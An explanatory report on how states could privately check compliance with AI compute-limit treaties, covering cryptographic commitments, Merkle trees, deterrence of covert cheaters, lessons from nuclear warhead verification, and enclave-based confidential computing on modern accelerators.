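# Trusted hardware or cryptographic proofs for checking AI treaty compliance in private

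## What does a private compliance check have to show, and to whom?

Verifying an AI agreement means finding out whether a state that promised to limit its development or use of artificial intelligence has kept that promise. Many proposals limit computation, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised processors (accelerators, or AI chips) running for months, and few companies can make them. A training run performs an enormous number of arithmetic operations on a body of data to produce the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. If a state opened its weights, data and code to a rival's inspectors so that they could count the operations, it would give the rival the model while showing that it had built it within the rules.

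A private compliance check shows inspectors whether a party is complying with a treaty without giving them access to the information being checked. The two leading techniques are enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs. An enclave is a sealed area of a processor that runs the check and signs the result. A zero-knowledge proof lets its reader verify mathematically that a statement is true without learning anything else.

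### Two fears

The inspected state has its computing checked and has secrets to protect. The verifying state wants assurance that the inspected state kept the rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, calls them the Prover and the Verifier, terms from cryptography. In the paper, the Prover may be a company or a government that answers for the companies on its territory, and the Verifier may be a government or a third party.

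The check produces a verdict, a short agreed answer such as "within the limit" or "not within the limit". The verifying state fears a false pass, a verdict of "compliant" when the inspected state has broken the rule. The inspected state fears a leak, meaning any information beyond the verdict that reaches the other side. Evidence that helps prevent a false pass can also cause a leak. For example, a complete log of what each chip did would settle the operation count, but it would also expose the model's architecture and the developer's training methods. Baker and colleagues note that avoiding leaks has been politically crucial to verification in the past, and that the AI industry has an unusual amount to lose from leaks of weights, algorithms, training data and user data.

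Even yes-or-no answers can leak confidential information if the verifying state may choose its questions. It could ask whether a run stayed under 10<sup>26</sup> operations, then under half of that, then under three quarters, and so on. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so ten answers narrow it about a thousandfold. The two sides therefore have to agree on the questions, and how often each side may ask them, before the first check.

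In a reciprocal treaty, each state both checks the other and is checked itself. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) frame the problem as how the governments of the United States and China would each check that the other was following a bilateral agreement. Each government therefore has to consider both whether a method could leak its own secrets and whether it would let the other cheat. If both use the same equipment, a hidden weakness that lets one state read its rival's data also exposes its own data, and a loophole that one state keeps for its military programmes is also open to its rival.

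### One declared run

Suppose a state declares a training run on 10,000 accelerators, each capable of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, roughly the peak rate of Nvidia's H100 chip in 16-bit arithmetic. The treaty limits any one run to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Before the check, the state publishes hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the weights, data and code. Its rival wants a single yes-or-no answer on whether the run that produced these weights, from this data and with this code, stayed within the limit.

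The whole cluster can perform at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, so it needs at least 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, about 116 days, to reach the limit. If the verifying state could be sure of the number of chips and the dates, it would not need to check a 100-day run any further, since the cluster could not have done more than 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A 200-day run may have broken the limit, but it may also have stayed well under it, because chips in real runs spend time waiting for data and for one another and so work far below peak speed. The state could find out only by counting the operations actually performed. The treaty also has to define an operation, because an H100 performs about twice as many per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

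### Hashes, commitments, Merkle trees and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its hash, or to construct two different files with the same hash.

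These properties let a hash serve as a commitment, a short value that fixes data in advance without revealing it. In the example, the inspected state publishes the 64-character hash of its weights file. If it later submits a different file for the check, the hashes will not match. A rival could still test guesses about the data. If the verifying state suspects that the run used a particular public collection of web pages, it can hash that collection and compare the results. To prevent this, the inspected state mixes a long random number into the data before hashing and keeps the number secret.

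A commitment shows only that the data have not changed since the commitment was published. A state could commit to an invented dataset on the first day, and the hash would still match at every later check. Showing that the committed files match what the chips actually did requires other evidence, such as re-running part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart describe as difficult.

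A single hash is also clumsy for large records, since checking one page means hashing the whole record. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle solved this in the late 1970s with what is now called the Merkle tree. The party making the commitment cuts the record into blocks, hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until one hash remains. Only this last hash, called the root, serves as the commitment.

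In a toy version small enough to work by hand, the rule for combining two hashes is to multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 5, add the products, and keep the remainder after division by 97. Suppose the four blocks of a training log have hashes 12, 45, 7 and 88.

```
                 81   (root, published)
               /    \
             67      73
            /  \    /  \
          12   45  7    88
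        block  1   2   3   4
```

The left pair gives 3 × 12 + 5 × 45 = 261, which leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 97. The right pair gives 3 × 7 + 5 × 88 = 461, which leaves 73. Combining the two remainders the same way gives 3 × 67 + 5 × 73 = 566, which leaves 81, the number the inspected state publishes.

Later the verifying state asks for block 3. The inspected state hands over the block with two hashes, 88 and 67. The verifying state hashes the block and gets 7, combines 7 with 88 to get 73, combines 67 with 73 to get 81, and accepts. Had the inspected state substituted a doctored block with the hash 9, the same steps would have given 79 and then 14, and the fraud would be plain. The verifying state has not seen blocks 1, 2 or 4. (A rule with 97 possible results is of course easy to cheat. SHA-256 has about 10<sup>77</sup>.)

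Doubling the number of blocks adds only one hash to the evidence for each opened block, so a record of a billion blocks needs about thirty hashes per opened block, less than a kilobyte. Auditing a sample therefore takes little extra data, and the verifying state picks the blocks at random from a record that the inspected state can no longer alter. But opening a block reveals all of its contents, which may include what the inspected state wants to hide, so a private check has to open blocks inside an enclave or a proof.

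To make digital signatures, a signer generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps and a public key that it hands out. It computes each signature from the private key and the hash of a message. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature fits that message, but nobody without the private key can produce one. A state that has signed its declaration therefore cannot disown it later or claim that the rival altered it. Enclaves also sign, using a key built into the chip. But a signature shows only which key was used. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that would sign reports of their own location, and point out that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

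### The cheater who minds being caught

Cryptographers traditionally design against two sorts of opponent, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees, and one that may break the protocol in any way. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell added a third, which resembles a treaty state fairly closely. This covert adversary minds being caught, but cheats if it expects to get away with it. Their protocols guarantee that an honest party will detect cheating with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor, though some attempts may still succeed.

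Whether that is enough depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the gain from cheating. The cheater is deterred when *p* × *C* > *G*. If being caught costs 20 units and cheating gains 1, any chance of detection above 5% will do. If cheating gains 10, the chance has to exceed 50%. If it gains 25, certain detection does not deter. (The formula lets the cheater keep the gain even when caught. If detection also takes the gain away, a somewhat lower *p* suffices.)

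The verifying state can raise *p* by checking more. If the inspected state has falsified 1% of the blocks in a committed log, opening 100 random blocks will reveal at least one false block with a probability of about 63%, and opening 300 will do so with a probability of about 95%. Checking techniques do not determine the other two quantities. Baker and colleagues separate detection from punishment, as in nuclear non-proliferation, where the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects and refers apparent non-compliance to states. They also suggest that a refusal to cooperate could itself count as a presumed violation, which would remove the easiest way for a state that expects to fail to avoid being found in violation.

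Baker and colleagues reason that a cheater will choose the least-watched route, so the whole regime's chance of detecting cheating equals its chance on that route, however closely the others are watched. For private checks, that route is likely to be undeclared computing.

### Computing outside the declaration

Every method of private checking covers only declared computing. A flawless proof that the example run used 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would not show whether there is an undeclared cluster in another province. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two parts. For declared computing, the verifying state must establish that models and outputs were produced as claimed and have the properties the rule requires. For undeclared computing, it must establish that known data centres have accounted for all their use, and that no hidden data centres or scattered collections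 of chips exist. Enclaves and proofs help mainly with declared computing.

Small gaps in a state's accounting can add up to a lot of computation. Suppose the inspected state leaves out 1% of the example's capacity, or 100 accelerators. Together they perform 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second and reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, again about 116 days. For comparison, OpenAI reported about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations for training GPT-3 in 2020. The 100 accelerators would need about 32 years to reach the treaty limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a single gap of this size is tolerable under that limit. A hundred sites with the same gap could reach it in 116 days by pooling their work. A state could also use the 10<sup>24</sup> operations to further train an existing model for a purpose that the treaty forbids.

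Gaps of this size are also hard to detect. Baker and colleagues analyse only uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and they warn that small violations may be hard to distinguish from statistical noise with methods based on sampling and approximation. Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban on large training runs would lead cheaters to train covertly across many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

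A state's computing can also be located abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent roughly a fifth of China's AI computing remotely, and a third of what could train the most advanced models, the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. The estimate is rough. In April, before changing its model, the same newsletter put the overall share at more than a third. But at peak rate that many chips would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under a day, and a declaration limited to Chinese territory would omit them all. The US rule of 16 November 2026 on rented computing requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. It also requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exemption for buyers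 headquartered in the United States. A cluster just below the 760-chip threshold could perform about 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 116 days.

Closing the gap mostly means counting chips. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow. Each data centre would then keep a register of its work to show that too few chip-hours remained for a violation. Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear.

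### Where policy stands

Governments already use computing thresholds that rely on self-reporting. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. A 2023 US executive order required reports above 10<sup>26</sup>, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. There is as yet nothing to verify between the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but the official Chinese list of outcomes, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), does not mention verification. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes both measures as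 confidence-building rather than arms control because they have no means of enforcement or verification. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not explain what they cover or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained publicly how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two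 countries could turn governance goals into checkable claims, though they caution that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

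## How did nuclear arms control try to check warheads without seeing their designs?

Nuclear arms control faced the same two fears decades earlier. When a state promises to dismantle a warhead, its rival wants to be sure that the object entering the dismantling plant isn't a dummy. Seeing the design would settle the question, but every nuclear power keeps the amounts and arrangement of material in its warheads secret, and many argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids sharing them. Treaties have avoided the problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers, which are easier to track. New START, the last such treaty between the United States and Russia, did this too (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017, *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*). It has since expired, and according to *Reconstructions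 of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), no nuclear arms control agreement is now in force.

A state could cheat by passing off dummies as warheads and keeping the real ones. A good check has to catch both kinds of dummy that Vavrek and colleagues describe. An isotopic hoax has the right shape but uses cheaper material, such as reactor-grade plutonium instead of weapons-grade. A geometric hoax contains the right material in a useless form, such as rough slabs of plutonium instead of precisely made shells.

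### The information barrier

Warheads give off gamma rays and neutrons, whose numbers and energies depend on what is inside. An information barrier is a device that measures this radiation, analyses it out of sight and shows the inspectors only whether the object passed, for example with a green or red light.

The device can check an object by its attributes or against a template. For attributes, the two sides agree on a list of properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and the device tests for each. But once they have agreed on the thresholds, the inspected state knows exactly which dummies will pass, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston observed in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper. With a template, the device compares each object with a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine. This is harder to fool, but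 the device must store the template, which is itself secret.

American laboratories have built such devices since the late 1980s. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews the main ones. Brookhaven National Laboratory's CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) tested attributes and ran custom software without a general-purpose operating system. Later devices were more complicated. The system US researchers built for the Trilateral Initiative measured six attributes and needed five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP. Under that initiative, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked from 1996 to 2002 on checking material from weapons programmes. It ended when the politics changed, though scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Sandia National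 Laboratories took the template approach with TRIS (Trusted Radiation Identification System), which kept two computers in a tamper-proof case, one on the secret side and one on the open side.

In 2007 Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together. The UK government described this as the first attempt by a nuclear and a non-nuclear state to collaborate in the field. Their first device detected cobalt-60, which stood in for weapons material without posing a secrecy risk, and their second measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. They published the circuit diagrams and the software.

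Kütt and Glaser conclude that after thirty years of work no device had satisfied both sides. The inspected state needs assurance that the box cannot leak secrets, which arms controllers call certification. The inspectors need assurance that the light reflects a real measurement, which is called authentication. These requirements conflict. The box usually stays with the inspected state before an inspection, which gives that state time to tamper with it. Afterwards the inspectors would like to take the box apart, but the inspected state has good reason to refuse because the box has just handled secret data.

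Inspectors could hide a function in the box that stores the measurements for them to collect, and the inspected state could hide one that turns on the green light for a dummy. Each side therefore has to show that the box does only its stated job. Vavrek and colleagues call this exceedingly difficult for electronics and especially for software, and doubt that anyone will ever do it to both sides' satisfaction. Many of the boxes also contained commercial parts whose designs the manufacturers kept secret.

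### An Apple computer from the 1980s

Kütt and Glaser tried to build a template device simple enough to trust. They based it on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors, while processors from the early 1990s have millions. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502 and redrawn its whole circuit, and one project rebuilt it from separate transistors. The chip was also designed in the 1970s, so its designers could not have planted a weakness aimed at a warhead inspection whose hardware and software did not yet exist.

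The device counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at a typical rate of 2,000 per second. It sorts them by energy into 12 bins and calculates a score by adding up (*M* − *T*)² / *T* across the bins, where *M* is the measured count and *T* is the template's count. For example, a bin with 20,500 counts where the template has 20,000 adds 500² / 20,000, or 12.5, to the score. Random variation alone would add about 1 per bin. The scores clearly separated 150 measurements of the reference object, a cobalt-60 source, from 150 measurements of the same source with a little caesium-137 added. The software takes up about 4,000 bytes.

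The experiment used laboratory sources and no weapons material, and the pass mark of 100 was arbitrary. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the chip in the box was a real 6502, and Kütt and Glaser suggest doing this with X-ray microscopy or proof of the chip's age. The box still measures the secret and stores a template, so the inspected state has to trust it not to leak.

### Marbles in buckets

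Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed that the inspectors' equipment should never record the warhead's secret design. Barak is a cryptographer, and the idea came from zero-knowledge proofs. They published the best-known version in *Nature* in 2014. Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains it with a game between Alice, who plays the inspected state, and Bob, the inspector.

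Alice has two cups that she says contain the same number of marbles, and she wants to convince Bob without telling him the number. Suppose each cup holds 37. Out of Bob's sight, she first puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup goes into which bucket, Alice pours, and he counts 100 marbles in each. He has learned that the cups match but not how many marbles they held, because Alice would have prepared the buckets to reach 100 whatever the number was.

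Now suppose the second cup holds only 30. Alice can put 70 marbles in one bucket to hide this, but the trick works only if Bob pours the second cup into that bucket. If he pours it into the other bucket, he finds 107 marbles in one and 93 in the other. Alice has a 50% chance of getting away with it once and about a 3% chance of getting away with it five times in a row. When she is caught, Bob also learns that the cups differ by seven, so cheating puts her secret at risk.

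### The same game with neutrons

In the warhead version, the cups are a template warhead and the object under inspection, the marbles are neutrons, and the buckets are detectors. Glaser, Barak and Goldston described the method in their 2013 paper *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*. Both objects sit in sealed containers, and a beam of neutrons passes through each to an array of detectors. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike. They have no electronics. The bubbles remain after an exposure, so those from a second exposure add to those from the first.

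Before the inspection, the two sides agree on *N*<sub>max</sub>, the bubble count that a detector would reach with nothing in the beam. The inspectors announce the angles and positions they want to measure. The inspected state, which knows its own warhead, works out how many bubbles each detector should gain during the inspection and secretly exposes the detector to neutrons until it holds *N*<sub>max</sub> minus that number, a starting count called the preload. The inspectors then choose which detector of each pair goes behind the template and which goes behind the test object. If the two objects match, every detector ends up at about *N*<sub>max</sub>, and the image is flat.

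Glaser and colleagues used *N*<sub>max</sub> = 1,000 in their simulation. If a detector behind a thick part of the warhead should gain 400 bubbles, the inspected state preloads it with 600. Neutron counts vary at random, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected count, so the preload varies by about 24 and the measurement by 20. The squares of these figures add, so the total varies by √(600 + 400), or about 32. A detector behind a thin edge might have a preload of 150 and gain 850, and its total would also vary by about 32, as it would with nothing in the beam. The inspectors therefore learn nothing about the warhead from the total or its random variation.

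The preload has to be random for this to work. If the inspected state could set it to exactly 600, the total would vary by only 20, and inspectors who saw enough results could infer the 400 from that variation.

Suppose a dummy lets through 480 neutrons where the real warhead lets through 400. A detector with the genuine preload would reach 1,080, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the expected 1,000. Even with a real warhead, a detector's count would be that far off about once in ninety measurements. About four of the 367 detectors in the proposed array would therefore be that far off by chance, so one high reading is weak evidence of a dummy. The inspectors instead look at the whole array. For a real warhead, the squared differences from 1,000 average about 1,000. If the dummy shifted every detector by 80, they would average about 7,500.

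Glaser and colleagues simulated replacing the tungsten in a standard test object with lead. They set the test to wrongly fail 5% of genuine objects, which inspectors would then test again. With 60 to 65 detectors, the test missed fewer than 1% of the lead dummies.

### The experiments

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Aluminium and steel cubes under a hood stood in for the warhead, with a row of seven detectors behind them. The team ran each test ten times and added the counts, for an *N*<sub>max</sub> of 1,191. An object identical to the reference should score about 7.

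| Object presented | Score | Chance that an identical object scores as high |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Cubes swapped left to right | 453 | below 10<sup>-16</sup> |
| One steel cube added | 133 | below 10<sup>-16</sup> |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | 3 × 10<sup>-16</sup> |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The last change was the hardest to detect. About one genuine object in 77 would score as badly, and Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences of that size. Their tests used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

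They also calculated the odds for a state that presents several objects at once. Its best strategy is to submit only dummies, with matching preloads, alongside the one genuine reference. With ten objects in total, there is a one in ten chance that the inspectors put the one genuine preload behind the reference, and the cheating goes undetected. Otherwise at least one object is paired with the wrong preload. If the measurement misses such a mismatch 10% of the time, the state's chance of a false pass is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. A second independent round would cut that to under 4%.

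The method might not detect a fake warhead made with reactor-grade plutonium, because fast neutrons pass through different isotopes of plutonium in much the same way. In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at MIT independently proposed a method that does tell isotopes apart. It uses nuclear resonances, energies at which one isotope absorbs gamma rays strongly and others do not. A beam of gamma rays passes through the warhead, which absorbs part of the beam at the resonant energies of its isotopes. The rest strikes a foil containing the same isotopes in amounts that only the inspected state knows. The foil re-emits gamma rays at those energies, and the inspectors measure them.

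The foil hides the warhead's design because the signal depends on the thickness of both the foil and the warhead. A reading of 30 units could mean that the warhead let half the beam through to a foil that would give 60 units on its own, or 30% of the beam through to a foil that would give 100. As long as the foil stays the same, a genuine warhead will give the same reading as the template. Kemp and colleagues simulated a Soviet warhead, based on measurements scientists made in the Black Sea in 1989, and found that a pair of 21-second measurements could expose standard hoaxes.

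Vavrek and colleagues then tested the method on real equipment, using depleted uranium between layers of plastic in place of a warhead. The dummy contained lead instead, with its mass per unit of area matched to within 1%, so an ordinary X-ray would have shown little difference. The measurements distinguished the two with high confidence. The inspectors see the full gamma-ray spectrum, so they learn more than whether the object is genuine. But the inspected state can add plates of warhead material whose thickness the inspectors don't know, so anything they infer applies only to the object and plates combined.

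Hecla and Danagoulian (2018), in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, tried to combine the secrecy of the Princeton method with the sensitivity of the MIT one. They used slow neutrons, which uranium and plutonium isotopes also absorb at characteristic energies, and a mask shaped as the reverse of the warhead's pit, the hollow plutonium sphere at its centre. Their simulated pit had outer and inner diameters of 6.7 cm and 6.27 cm. Pit and mask together were 5 cm thick along every path, so they produced the same image as a flat plate. A neutron crossing the middle of the pit passes through 0.43 cm of plutonium and 4.57 cm of mask, while one that just grazes the inner surface passes through 2.36 cm of plutonium and 2.64 cm of mask.

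In the simulation, 100,000 neutrons, which a research reactor could supply in under a second, were enough to tell weapons-grade from reactor-grade plutonium with near certainty. With an extra layer of unknown composition on the mask, the inspectors could narrow the share of plutonium-239 only to between 70% and 93%. The method does not check a warhead's explosives, because slow neutrons barely penetrate them. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* later showed in an experiment with real neutrons that the comparison works. The inspectors could infer the combined mass of the object and its mask, but one or two kilograms of plutonium in the mask made that figure useless to them.

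The newest work combines neutron-beam measurements with an information barrier. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof-of-concept circuit, built from separate analogue parts, that counts neutrons only in a few chosen energy ranges, so it never records the full spectrum.

### The template problem and other objections

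All these comparisons can show that objects match, but not that any of them is a warhead. A panel of Sandia and Los Alamos specialists reviewed the 2014 protocol in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) and pointed out that a state's declared items could all match because they were all equivalent to an empty container. Inspectors therefore need some other way to establish that the template is genuine.

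The usual proposal is to take the template from a missile on active duty, chosen at random during an unannounced visit. Hecla and Danagoulian argue that such a warhead is likely to be real because the state's deterrent depends on it. A rival could still suspect that the state had installed a fake in advance, so Marleau and colleagues suggest picking several warheads from a large missile field and comparing them with one another. To cheat, a state would then have to put the same fake on most of its missiles. Once chosen, the template also has to stay under joint guard. Vavrek and colleagues treat the matter as an open question because a full answer needs classified knowledge of how a state handles its stockpile.

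Marleau and colleagues also found ways the protocol could reveal secret information. If a measurement fails, the image is no longer flat and shows part of the preload. In the extreme case, where the neutron source never switches on, the inspectors would see the entire preload. A small misalignment that recurs in every inspection could gradually reveal the warhead's outline. One remedy is to mix up the detectors before counting, so that nobody knows which position each came from, but the panel was unsure whether the spread of the counts would still reveal something. The inspectors would also want to see the equipment reject a known dummy, which would expose the preload too. Sandia has since developed CONFIDANTE, a system that needs no secret preload, according to Research & Development World.

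Each measurement may also take from tens of minutes to hours, and the panel thought that a few dozen per warhead was the realistic maximum. With so few tests, one false alarm could become a diplomatic incident. The panel most strongly praised letting inspectors choose detectors and objects late in the process. It thought this would be useful with any kind of detector because inspectors would need to trust the equipment less.

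### What carries over to AI

That late choice carries over most directly to checking AI training. If the inspected state has committed to its training log before it learns which blocks the verifying state will open, it has to make the whole log convincing, just as the warhead's owner has to prepare every preload honestly. Checks are also much easier to repeat with digital records than with neutron beams, so the verifying state can ask for hundreds of blocks, where warhead inspectors could make only a few dozen measurements.

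The case for simple devices applies less well to AI hardware. An Nvidia H100 has about 80 billion transistors, some 19 million times as many as the 6502, and nobody can check it transistor by transistor. A small separate device could count or record what the accelerators do, and each side could supply its own and compare the results, but a check that re-runs part of the training needs modern chips. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, Philippe and d'Errico (2020) gave up on trusted electronics even for neutron detection, because an adversary can alter hardware below the level of the transistor and extract its keys. They instead made the sensor material itself hard to copy. An enclave relies on trusted electronics and a key in the chip, so both sides would have to trust it, as they would an information barrier, even though it is far more complicated.

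Zero-knowledge proofs follow the other approach, in which the inspectors never receive the secret. In the warhead protocols, the laws of physics connect the measurement to the object. Lead declared as plutonium would still not absorb at plutonium's resonances. But a computation has no radiation signature, and although chips draw power and give off heat, these reveal little about which program is running. A valid proof, like a commitment, could therefore still rest on an invented record.

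Warhead checks also depend on custody. Inspectors can seal a warhead, follow it to the dismantling plant and count it as dismantled. Model weights, by contrast, are a file that a state can copy in minutes without altering the original. Deleting the declared copy in front of inspectors would not show that no other copy exists.

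## How does an enclave produce a verdict, and at what cost?

An enclave serves the same purpose as the information barrier in a warhead inspection, but it also signs its verdict, so the verifying state can check the result remotely.

### From the agreed program to the signed verdict

Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing Proofs*, describe how an enclave can stand in for a mathematical proof. The two sides agree on a program that takes public and private inputs and tests whether some property holds. For the declared training run, the check would go like this:

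1. The two states write a short program that adds up the operations recorded in a training log and compares the total with the limit. Each state reviews the source code and compiles it on its own computers. If they fix the compiler and every library in advance, both get the same file and so the same hash.
2. The inspected state loads the program into an enclave, along with the public inputs. These are the limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the Merkle root that the state published for its log, and a random number that the verifying state has just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
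3. The chip hashes the program and the public inputs as it loads them. Engineers call this hash a measurement. The chip stops all other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing the enclave's contents, and encrypts whatever it sends out to the separate memory chips.
4. The inspected state feeds in the secret log. The program recomputes the Merkle root, stops if it differs from the published one, and otherwise counts the operations.
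5. The chip signs a short report containing the measurement and the verdict. The manufacturer has certified the chip's signing key with its vendor root key.
6. The verifying state confirms that the signature traces back to the vendor root key, that the measurement matches the program it compiled itself, and that the public inputs are the agreed ones.

Counting chips could not settle whether the 200-day run in the earlier example stayed within the limit, because it showed only that the cluster could have performed up to 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the log shows that the accelerators averaged 40% of peak, the program calculates a total of 6.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and returns the verdict "within the limit". At 60%, the total would be 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup>, just over the limit. In both cases, the verifying state learns neither the average nor the total.

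The report cannot reveal more than that, because the chip takes the measurement before the log enters the enclave and only the verdict depends on the log. The report is also small. On a laptop, Russinovich and colleagues checked a 2,355-byte compressed report from an Intel enclave in 27 milliseconds and a 640-byte one from an AMD enclave in 13 milliseconds.

In their design the program produces a report only when the property holds, but a treaty check would have to sign a report either way. Even then, the inspected state, which runs the machine, could discard an unwelcome report and blame a crash, so the treaty would have to treat a missing report as a refusal to cooperate. The enclave may also sign a false verdict if a cosmic ray flips a bit during the count and nothing detects it, whereas a mathematical proof with the same fault would fail its check. Russinovich and colleagues suggest building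 redundant checks into the program to catch such faults.

Commercial customers use enclaves mainly to stop the owner of a rented machine from reading their data. In this check, the inspected state owns both the machine and the data, so hiding the data from the machine's owner matters little. The enclave instead has to stop the state from tampering with the count. Whether a chip can do that against a state with physical access to it is a separate question.

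Like a commitment, the signature does not show that the log is true. To rule out an invented log, the verifying state would need the accelerators that do the training to write the log themselves, under software it can identify. Baker and colleagues propose this as one layer of verification, in which security features built into AI chips ensure that the chips record traces of their activity for confidential analysis. The enclave then has to cover the training as well as the counting.

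### Processes, virtual machines and accelerators

Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions), whose first applications appeared around 2014, protects a single program. This suits the counting check because the two states have only a short program to review. Early versions limited how much memory a program could use, and developers had to write software specially for them.

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Existing software runs in this confidential virtual machine with little or no change, but the trusted computing base then includes an operating system and its drivers. An attacker who takes over the operating system after launch could alter programs that the chip has already measured. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how designers limit this risk by leaving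 out everything the application does not need, such as remote login and tools for installing software. Settings that the measurement does not cover are another weakness.

Neither kind protects training by itself, because an accelerator has its own processor and memory outside the main processor (CPU). NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its accelerators with the H100. When the accelerator starts, it checks and measures its own firmware, the built-in software that controls it. NVIDIA explains that the accelerator then opens an encrypted session with the driver inside the CPU's enclave and signs its own report. The software in the virtual machine can check that report before sending the accelerator any data, and can attach it to the CPU's report.

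The verifying state therefore has to trust two manufacturers, such as Intel for the CPU and NVIDIA for the accelerator. It also needs a list of the measurements that genuine, up-to-date firmware should produce. NVIDIA runs an online service that checks measurements against such a list, according to its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

### A job that spans thousands of chips

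On Blackwell, the generation after the H100, NVIDIA's confidential mode can cover all eight accelerators in a server and encrypts the traffic between them. Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that NVIDIA announced in January 2026, extends this to 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat calls it the first confidential platform to cover a whole rack, and NVIDIA says the rack's chips are in full production.

A cluster of 10,000 accelerators would still consist of 1,250 Blackwell servers or 139 of the new racks. The verifying state would have to establish that the reports came from 10,000 different chips, that all of them worked on the declared job, and that chips swapped in after failures reported too. If each accelerator's report took as long to check as the Intel one, a laptop could check the signatures on all 10,000 in about four and a half minutes. Linking the reports to one another is harder. The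 abstract of an NVIDIA talk at CC Summit (2026), an industry conference, calls it a challenge to attest dozens of accelerators, CPUs and switches as one system, and a training cluster has thousands.

Confidential computing can also slow communication between servers. Large training runs normally let the network card write directly into an accelerator's memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this on the Blackwell servers tested in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Data must instead pass from the accelerator to its CPU, then to the other server's CPU and on to that server's accelerator, crossing the slow encrypted link between CPU and accelerator at both ends. An emerging standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, would let network cards join the enclave and restore the direct route, but the tested system did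 not yet support it.

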